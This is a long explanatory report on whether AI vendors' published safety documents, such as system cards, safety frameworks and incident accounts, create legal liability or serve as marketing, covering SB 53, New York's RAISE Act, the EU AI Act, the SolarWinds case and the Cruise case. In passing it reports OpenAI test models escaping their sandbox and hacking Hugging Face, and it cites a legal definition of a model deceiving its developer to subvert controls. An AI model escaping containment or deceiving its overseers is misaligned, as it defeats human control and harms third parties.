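# Does voluntary safety disclosure by AI vendors change liability, or is it marketing?

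## What AI vendors publish about safety, and how much of it is still voluntary

Safety disclosure means AI companies publishing how they test, secure and limit their systems, and what has gone wrong with them. It ranges from long technical reports released with a new model to certificate badges on a web page for corporate buyers. For most of the industry's history, no American law required any of it, but the larger companies published anyway. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first state law on the subject, the California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made published safety frameworks an "industry best practice". It legislated because it also found that not every developer was reporting enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

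People disagree about what safety disclosure achieves. A vendor that publishes a warning about its own model might expose itself to a lawsuit or make one easier to defend. A bank that reads the warning might choose the safer product, or it might just choose the one with the better-written document. Much depends on who writes each kind of disclosure, whether anyone outside the company checks it, and whether the company was required to publish it.

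### The documents

The system card is the most familiar safety document that AI vendors publish. It descends from the model card, a short standard form that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for recording what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people and what data went into it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a survey of these documents by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, uses "system card" only for documents about a whole product, in which several models may work together. In practice the names now overlap, and the recent state laws accept either.

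The vendor writes the model card and decides what goes in it. Meta's card for LLaMA, in March 2023, broke the training data down by source, including 67 percent from a filtered web crawl called CCNet and 4.5 percent from the code site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, that July, Meta said only that it had used a "new mix" of publicly available data, with none from its own products. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training method. NTIA observed that readers of such documents have trouble comparing models and distinguishing deliberate omissions from things the developer does not know.

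Red-teaming summaries usually appear in the system card. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to make the model misbehave. It then published some of the harmful answers they got from an early version beside the released version's answers. OpenAI chose the testers and the examples, and noted in the card that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. Such summaries omit most of the attacks that worked. This is reasonable, since a full list would serve as a manual, but it leaves readers unable to judge how hard the testers had to try.

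Safety frameworks came later. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sets "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities before Anthropic may proceed. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can amend the policy, as it has several times. Frameworks concentrate on catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and mostly don't cover harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

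Vendors also publish incident accounts, which describe their own failures. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In such cases the vendor writes the account of its own failure, and outsiders rarely have the logs they would need to check it, although a hacked company has some evidence of its own.

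Security pages and certificates are the only kind of disclosure that outside professionals routinely check. Anthropic's Trust Center, for example, lists SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and certificates under the international standards ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (the management of AI). The assessors examine the organisation, including who can reach customer data, how staff approve changes, and whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate is not evidence that the model is safe from users who try to make it do something harmful. The full SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns little more than that the report exists.

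### Three degrees of choice

AI vendors have varying control over their safety disclosures. Some disclosure is voluntary, so the company can choose whether to publish. Some is self-written, meaning the law requires the company to publish a document and follow it, but lets the company decide the content. Some is prescribed, meaning the law sets the content too.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosures that developers write themselves. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described the bill as "very light-touch". The law covers "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside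 assessors, and its security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The statute sets no capability thresholds of its own. It requires a company only to describe its approach to outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a self-described commitment rather than a mandate.

The law gets its force from holding developers to their own frameworks. A developer that fails to comply with its framework violates the law, so a company that promises little has little to breach. The duty to comply was at issue in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

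In addition to the framework, SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. Every frontier developer must state details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third parties were involved. A system card that contains these items satisfies this requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed, as far as the reasons for redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The law's civil-penalty clause applies only to large developers, not to those below the revenue threshold.

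SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the public gets only an annual summary with the names removed. The definition is narrow. With one exception, an incident must involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that the Hugging Face hack met none of these criteria. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

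New York and Illinois built on the same template. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic; the California wording lacks that phrase. It also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

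Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes transparency reports due a year before frameworks. It also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because a developer that sells nationwide will operate in all of them.

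The European Union's AI Act requires more, though much of the documentation goes to officials, not the public. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform the businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists a mandatory template for that summary. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", a threshold one-tenth of the American one. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attack.

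A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, as Houthoff's *AI Act* says, but companies that don't sign it have the same duties. A provider of a systemic-risk model that neither signs an approved code nor meets a European standard must prove to the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
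|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit 1 Jan 2028 | Duties 2 Aug 2025; fines 2 Aug 2026 |
| **Model threshold (training operations)** | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²³ and able to generate language; systemic risk over 10²⁵ |
| **Heavier duties for** | Revenue over $500m | Revenue over $500m | Revenue over $500m | Systemic-risk models |
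| **Must publish** | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| **Incident report to government** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Without undue delay (systemic-risk models) |
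| **Maximum penalty** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces** | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European cap of 3 percent is at least fifteen times as high and grows with the company, while the state caps are fixed. Fines for several violations would add up, though, and a public finding that a company misled people about catastrophic risk would hurt it more than the fine.

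Much safety disclosure is still voluntary. The three state frontier laws impose no obligations on developers below the computing threshold or on deployers, the businesses that use a vendor's system with their own staff or customers. Even large developers can choose whether to publish tests for biased answers, poor medical advice or leaks of customer data, if the harm would fall short of a catastrophe. Narrower statutes regulate some of these areas. California already requires developers to post documentation about their training data, and in September 2026 it enacted a requirement for independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. Security certificates and public accounts of incidents are still voluntary under all three frontier laws.

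The boundary between voluntary and mandatory disclosure is moving in more than one direction. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (18 September 2026) that Governor Gavin Newsom, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue, ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Federal policy has leaned towards voluntary measures. Latham & Watkins note that a June executive order set up a government review of new frontier models that is voluntary for companies, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met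 the president at the end of September to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

### Three routes to liability

None of the three state laws lets a person harmed by an AI system sue because a developer breached its publishing or reporting duties. SB 53 lets a developer's risk staff sue if the company retaliates against them for whistleblowing, but only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties. Each of the three laws also has a clause preserving rights and remedies under other law, so the ordinary law of false statements and injury still applies to a vendor that has filed every document on time. That law offers three main routes to a claim.

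One is the misleading statement. Consumer law forbids deception, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a matter that affects their choices, and securities law protects investors in a similar way. Neither reaches puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, illustrate the line between a promise and a boast with a suit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving unit, Cruise. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court threw out the claims over "fully driverless", since investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the claims over "Level 4" go forward, because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could measure the cars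 against it. (That was a ruling on whether the case could proceed, and settled nothing about whether Cruise had lied.)

To prove negligence, an injured person must show that the vendor owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and caused the harm as a result. They do not have to show that anyone was misled. Published safety documents can be evidence of what the vendor knew and what care it thought appropriate.

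Product liability law focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. A product may be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous when a safer one was feasible, or because the maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. In some of these claims, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Defendants dispute whether an AI system counts as a "product".

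Suppose a system card reports, deep in a technical section, that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in very long conversations, and a user is harmed after one. If the vendor's sales page promised safeguards that hold at any length, the card is evidence that the promise was false. In a negligence claim, the card shows that the vendor knew of the weakness, and the parties would then argue over what a careful company would have done about it. In a product claim, the vendor may point to the card as a warning, and the user's lawyers will reply that no ordinary user reads system cards.

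Whether disclosure changes liability or is only marketing is therefore really three questions. The first is whether publishing makes a vendor easier or harder to hold legally responsible, and for which statements. The second is whether businesses, insurers and investors act differently because of what they read. The third is whether vendors fix more of the problems their tests find when they have to publish the tests. The answers need not agree. A vendor could lose a lawsuit because of a system card that had no effect on what customers bought or how the model was trained.

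## Four views of what safety disclosure does

Four views recur in arguments about safety disclosure. Some people think a vendor's public promises are legally binding, and others think the law should protect vendors who are candid. Some regard most disclosure as marketing, while others think disclosure makes AI systems safer because outsiders can look for faults. Few people hold only one of these views, and some of the best arguments for one view come from people better known for another.

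### Disclosure binds the vendor

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to test their systems, internally and with outsiders, and to report publicly what the systems could and could not do. Four days later *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a post from the law firm Kelley Drye, disputed that the commitments were merely voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even if no law required the promise. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States.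 On the same reasoning, it could act against an AI company that falsely tells the public it tests for certain risks.

The post acknowledges that the commitments use words like "developing" and "prioritizing", which are hard to violate, and that the companies agreed only to what they were willing to do. But the FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, including what it implies, rather than reading it as a contract lawyer would. One hedged clause may therefore not protect a company if the page as a whole is reassuring. State authorities have nearly identical powers. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as the post notes, so judges have had fewer chances to rule on this approach than the number of cases suggests.

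FTC staff took a similar line in January 2024 guidance for companies that sell access to AI models. They wrote that these companies must keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", including in promotional material. The guidance was mainly about promises to protect customers' data, but staff also warned against deceptive omissions, a point that extends naturally to system cards.

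Negligence law offers another way to the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through the ordinary law of injury. It relies on a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The legal test is therefore reasonable practice, even where common practice falls short of it. To decide what is reasonable for AI developers, a court could use the risk-management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's guidance suggests that developers have a plan to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think a company that has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and endorsed such standards will struggle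 to argue that following them was unreasonable.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from early 2025, Wildeford explains that if several companies adopt a safety practice and experts endorse it, a court may come to treat it as part of reasonable care, even if not every company follows it. A vendor's published framework could then help set the standard for a competitor that never published one.

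Watchdog groups make the argument more bluntly. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to this model. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, calls the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

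### The law should reward candour

A company that tests its model thoroughly for dangerous behaviour creates a written record of that behaviour. Kierans and colleagues expect that a court hearing an injury claim would consider a developer's actual practices, including any revealed only under subpoena. A company that never ran the tests has less to hand over. If the law treats the diligent company no better than the careless one, or worse because its records are fuller, the safest legal strategy is to test lightly and write little down.

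Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described a similar pressure inside the company. Under earlier versions of the policy, a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes his description of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. The pressure in that case was commercial rather than legal, but the incentive is much the same, because an honest finding hurts the company that makes it.

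In the more hopeful version of this view, Kierans and colleagues think that documentation can make AI development both safer and cheaper, drawing on industries that have dealt with serious hazards for longer. They cite research that described how Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster, habitually practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while keeping its paperwork formally correct. A developer that has to record its risk trade-offs, and its reasons for them, will find such facts harder to overlook. It can later use the same records to show a court that it took care. They also argue, using aviation as an example, that heavy documentation can help an industry innovate because everyone knows who is responsible for what.

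One proposal goes further and would cap the liability of developers that earn a federal safety certificate. It is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. To earn this protection, a developer would have to satisfy an outside certifier, and publishing a document of its own choosing would not be enough.

Legislators have proposed simpler exchanges. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits over errors in professional use if they publish a model card and design specifications. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), doctors, lawyers and engineers remain responsible for the advice they give, so they need to know what a tool can and cannot do before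 they rely on it. Developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Publication would give professionals the information they need and developers some certainty. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), adds that limited transparency makes it hard for courts to allocate blame fairly.

OpenAI has backed a broader trade in Illinois, SB 3444, which would protect developers that publish a safety plan from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter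 liability bills, objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Someone could agree that the bill is too generous to developers and still think that a developer who reveals more, and lets others check it, deserves better treatment than one who reveals nothing.

### Disclosure is mostly marketing

Critics often call this safety-washing, which means giving a misleading impression that a product or company is safe or puts safety first. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which is making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train AI models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected more people to present their projects as safety work as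 more money and talent flowed into AI safety. The word may be older than the post, since one commenter remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018, though Scholl had searched before writing and found little.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later used the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares Scholl's title. They apply it to improvements in a model's general ability that someone misrepresents as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks, the standard tests for such qualities as ethical judgement, rise as models become more capable overall. A vendor could therefore train a bigger model, correctly report that its safety score rose, and present this as an advance in safety without having worked on safety specifically.

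*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) applies the term to disclosure itself, when companies publish information or satisfy formal measures without making their systems meaningfully safer. It also acknowledges that developers, who know which results they left out, have an incentive to disclose selectively because they want their products to look good.

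One argument against self-written safety rules is that companies judge their own compliance with them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that they do so under commercial pressure that grows with the stakes. Gallagher attributes the problem to competition rather than negligent staff. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors that don't, so it tends not to keep a commitment that would delay a product. It can read an awkward rule narrowly, ignore it or rewrite it. Gallagher also cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind large training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, even if a company sincerely cared about safety at the start.

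The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reaches a similar verdict by asking a panel of experts to grade the companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) accuses the leaders of several companies of reassuring the public while acting differently in business and with legislators. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and describes the companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised the concern, based on the index, that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the FTC that all seven companies behind the White House pledges had failed to fulfill them, and that state legislators therefore had to step in.

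Some critics extend the charge to the outside testers named in system cards. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a March 2026 essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, points out that AI companies decide whether evaluators get access to a model, when they get it and what confidentiality terms they must sign. Staff also move between the companies and the evaluation groups. The essay concludes that evaluators end up helping the companies' public relations, because readers take their silence about a danger as reassurance. One reader of the essay objected that evaluators' work had helped get several AI laws passed, and another that a law requiring companies to accept outside testing is easier to pass when competent testers already exist.

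The critics fear that empty disclosure does more harm than wasting readers' time, because a company that can win trust with a well-written document has less reason to pay for the expensive work the document describes. A reader of Wildeford's essay suggested that, because the technology is moving so fast, even a short period of false reassurance could leave the public worse off than if companies had made no commitments at all.

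### Publication makes systems safer

Only the vendor can fix a danger that only the vendor knows about. Once the vendor publishes its tests, researchers can repeat them and dispute the results, and rivals can copy safeguards that work. Buyers can ask why one product lacks a test that another passed. Officials learn which dangers to ask about.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and several of its writers are academics who study how much AI companies reveal. The report describes "systemic opacity" in important areas of the industry and argues that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. Its motto is "trust but verify", so it doesn't rely on publication alone but pairs it with protection for whistleblowers,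 legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. These measures would make a false entry in a system card riskier for the vendor, because an employee could report it safely and an outsider could rerun the test.

Selective disclosure may also become harder as documents accumulate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes that a model's card agree with its acceptable-use policy and licence, so that a company cannot easily play down a risk in one document while forbidding the corresponding use in another. Comparisons between companies also put some pressure on them to disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies only on what they had made public. This rewards companies that publish more, though a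 company may have good security reasons for keeping some practices private.

The AI companies make much the same argument to legislators. Gallagher reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a way to make every company explain how it evaluates and reduces risks, and OpenAI now wants that law to go further. A company that already publishes has an obvious commercial reason to want its competitors to publish too, though that does not make the argument wrong.

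Voluntary publication can also serve as a trial run for regulation. Wildeford compares it with early aviation, in which airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and regulators later built on them. Legislators who copy a practice that companies already follow have some evidence that it is workable. Dean Ball, whose argument Gallagher discusses, thinks SB 53's decision to leave the content of frameworks open is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for officials to settle on the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but wants an expert body independent of the companies to write the standards.

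In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation programmes for industry, says that sharing information helps governments and companies understand a risk. It cautions that holding a company to account usually also requires agreed standards, independent evaluation and a way to tell whether the company's conduct matches its commitments.

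### How far the views conflict

These views conflict less than their holders make it sound. A promise made as marketing can still be enforceable, because consumer-protection law has always covered advertising. In July 2026 the FTC proposed that a company's steering an AI model away from correct answers without telling users could count as deceptive. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the agency quoted AI companies' own marketing as evidence that they had promised accuracy.

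Mixed motives are also normal. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might have asked for a stronger California law partly to prevent catastrophe, but also to hinder competitors and improve its reputation after its models hacked Hugging Face. Critics of the industry can also value what it publishes. When the Future of Life Institute released an earlier edition of its index, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed "a win for transparency" because five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. The Midas Project argues both that frameworks are legally binding and that companies write them to suit themselves.

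The sharpest conflict is between enforcing vendors' promises and protecting vendors from lawsuits. When a safe harbor blocks a lawsuit, that lawsuit can no longer hold the vendor to reasonable care. A legislature could reduce the conflict by protecting a vendor that admits a weakness while leaving it liable for lying about one, and the U.S. Senate bill excludes fraud and knowing misrepresentation from its protection. But a vendor that chooses which tests to run can report every result truthfully and still leave out an important danger.

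The two sides can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy. Gallagher interprets this as the company minimising its legal commitments. Someone who supports giving companies legal credit for candour could answer that any careful company will do this when its more ambitious promises bring only legal risk.

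Seven questions of fact divide the four views:

- Do regulators and courts enforce specific safety claims, or are most claims too vague to break?
- When an AI system injures someone, do the vendor's published tests and warnings help the vendor or the person suing?
- Do vendors that admit failures suffer more for it than vendors that keep quiet?
- Do outside auditors and evaluators bring out facts that the vendor would have omitted, or do they mostly lend their names to its account?
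- Do customers, insurers and investors act differently because of what vendors publish?
- Do vendors do what their published documents commit them to?
- Does having to publish lead vendors to fix problems they would otherwise have left alone?

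## When a published safety statement becomes enforceable

Regulators and investors have brought enough cases over published safety and security claims to show roughly which statements are enforceable. Most ended in settlements or in rulings on whether a suit could go ahead, so they are a better guide to which claims can bring a company to court than to which would cause it to lose.

### The test, step by step

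Whoever challenges a statement must first identify the sentence or figure at issue, or the omission that makes the rest misleading. A court or agency then reads the statement as its audience would, meaning a reasonable consumer in an FTC case and a reasonable investor in a securities case. That reading depends heavily on context, because a company can set the meaning of a loose term by explaining it each time it uses it.

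The next question is whether the statement is specific enough to be proven false. If a company reports a test it never ran, evidence could easily prove that. But a judge will usually treat a company's claim to "care deeply" about safety as puffery, because no evidence could disprove it.

A false statement must also have mattered to the people who heard it. Under the FTC's version of this rule, a claim is material if it is "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product, according to 2026 comments to the agency from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours light regulation. In securities law, a missing fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information.

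The bodies of law differ most on the last step, which concerns what the speaker knew. The FTC can act against a company that honestly believed its own claim, and it expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Investors who sue for fraud have a much harder job. They must allege specific facts that strongly suggest the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and they must show that they relied on it and lost money as a result.

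State consumer laws mostly follow the FTC Act but give more people the power to enforce them. In June 2026 Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive-practices law. The state sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also alleged fraudulent misrepresentation, which ordinarily requires proof of knowledge or recklessness. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by "Not so." These are allegations, but they show a state using a vendor's safety page as the starting point for a lawsuit.

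| | FTC Act | State consumer law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose understanding counts** | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group the company was addressing | Usually the same | A reasonable investor |
| **Must the speaker have known?** | No | Usually not, though knowledge can raise penalties | Yes, or been reckless, in investors' fraud suits; carelessness is enough for some government claims |
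| **Must someone have lost money?** | No | Not when the state sues; usually when a consumer does | Yes when investors sue; no when the government does |
| **Who can sue** | The FTC | The state's Attorney General and, in most states, consumers | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors |
| **Usual result** | An order on future claims, with penalties for breaking it | An order, penalties, sometimes refunds | Damages or penalties |

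A vendor that sincerely believed a false claim could therefore lose to the FTC and defeat its own shareholders over the same sentence.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies use to manage their networks. In 2020 hackers, probably from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to its Orion product and gained potential access to thousands of customers. The company's website had a page called the Security Statement, which described its password rules, limits on staff access, methods for writing secure software and use of a NIST cybersecurity framework.

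In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues). The SEC alleged that the company had exaggerated its security on its website and in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, and had understated the risks in its official filings. The SEC also alleged that the company's first report of a cyberattack was incomplete and that its internal controls were inadequate.

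In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts were puffery. He held that its report of the attack had to be read as written while it was still investigating, and that the SEC was relying on hindsight. He also rejected the SEC's use of a law on internal accounting controls, which he said concerned the integrity of financial transactions, not flaws in software. SolarWinds had misclassified two security incidents, but he found that this did not prove its system for reporting problems to management was broken.

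The SEC's claims based on SolarWinds's mandatory filings failed. Its only surviving claim concerned the Security Statement, a page SolarWinds had published voluntarily for customers, and covered only the passages on passwords and access controls. Engelmayer reasoned that anyone could read the page, so it belonged to the total mix of information about the company, and that the SEC had alleged enough facts to suggest that practice differed materially from the description. AI vendors' security pages and system cards are much closer to the Security Statement than to an annual report.

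The SEC's case then weakened. By April 2025, when SolarWinds asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, the SEC had agreed to a joint statement of facts. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that in this document the agency acknowledged that SolarWinds did carry out practices described in the Security Statement, including role-based staff access and password complexity rules, which were the subjects of the surviving claim. The SEC still opposed the company's motion and sought to prove that the Security Statement was misleading.

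The SEC's case faced other difficulties too. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown had not drafted the page, and that SolarWinds had posted it for customers nearly a year before its shares went on sale to the public. The SEC would have had to show that the defendants misled investors through a page posted before the public could invest. A consumer-protection agency could have avoided that problem by treating the customers as the audience.

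In July 2025 the parties told the judge they had reached a settlement in principle. They got three extensions to finish the paperwork, but on 20 November they instead filed a dismissal that prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown gave up only possible claims against the government over the litigation. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", as the lawyer Caleb Skeath reports.

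Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this history. The 2024 ruling supports the view that voluntary statements are binding, since a judge allowed a fraud claim to rest on one. But no court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and the SEC's concession suggests much of it was true. SolarWinds still spent two years defending the statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues add that state regulators, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs can all use such statements whatever the SEC does, and that a future SEC may change course again.

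### Cruise and "Level 4"

Investors sued General Motors and Cruise after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. In the full opinion, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw), the court's distinction between "Level 4" and "fully driverless" is more than a simple contrast between a technical term and a boast.

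Under the engineering standard, a Level 4 system has to perform the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for. If something goes wrong, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote staff manually directed Cruise's cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that the cars often failed in the middle of traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for staff to retrieve them. Judge Shalina Kumar found that these allegations, if true, would mean the cars did not meet the standard. Cruise argued that stopping in the road could be what the standard required, but she considered that a factual dispute to be resolved later.

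Kumar dismissed the investors' challenge to "fully driverless" because the phrase was true on the only reasonable reading, not because it was puffery. GM executives had repeatedly explained that it meant no safety driver in the car. Cruise's published safety report and the press had both described its remote operators. The investors alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle to support its cars, but the cars could have that support and still have nobody in the driver's seat.

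Kumar's finding on a similar phrase was less favorable to Cruise. Dan Ammann, then its chief executive, had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Although that is ordinary English with no engineering standard behind it, Kumar thought a reasonable investor could take it to mean that no human was involved at all, in the car or elsewhere. She found that the investors had adequately alleged it was false.

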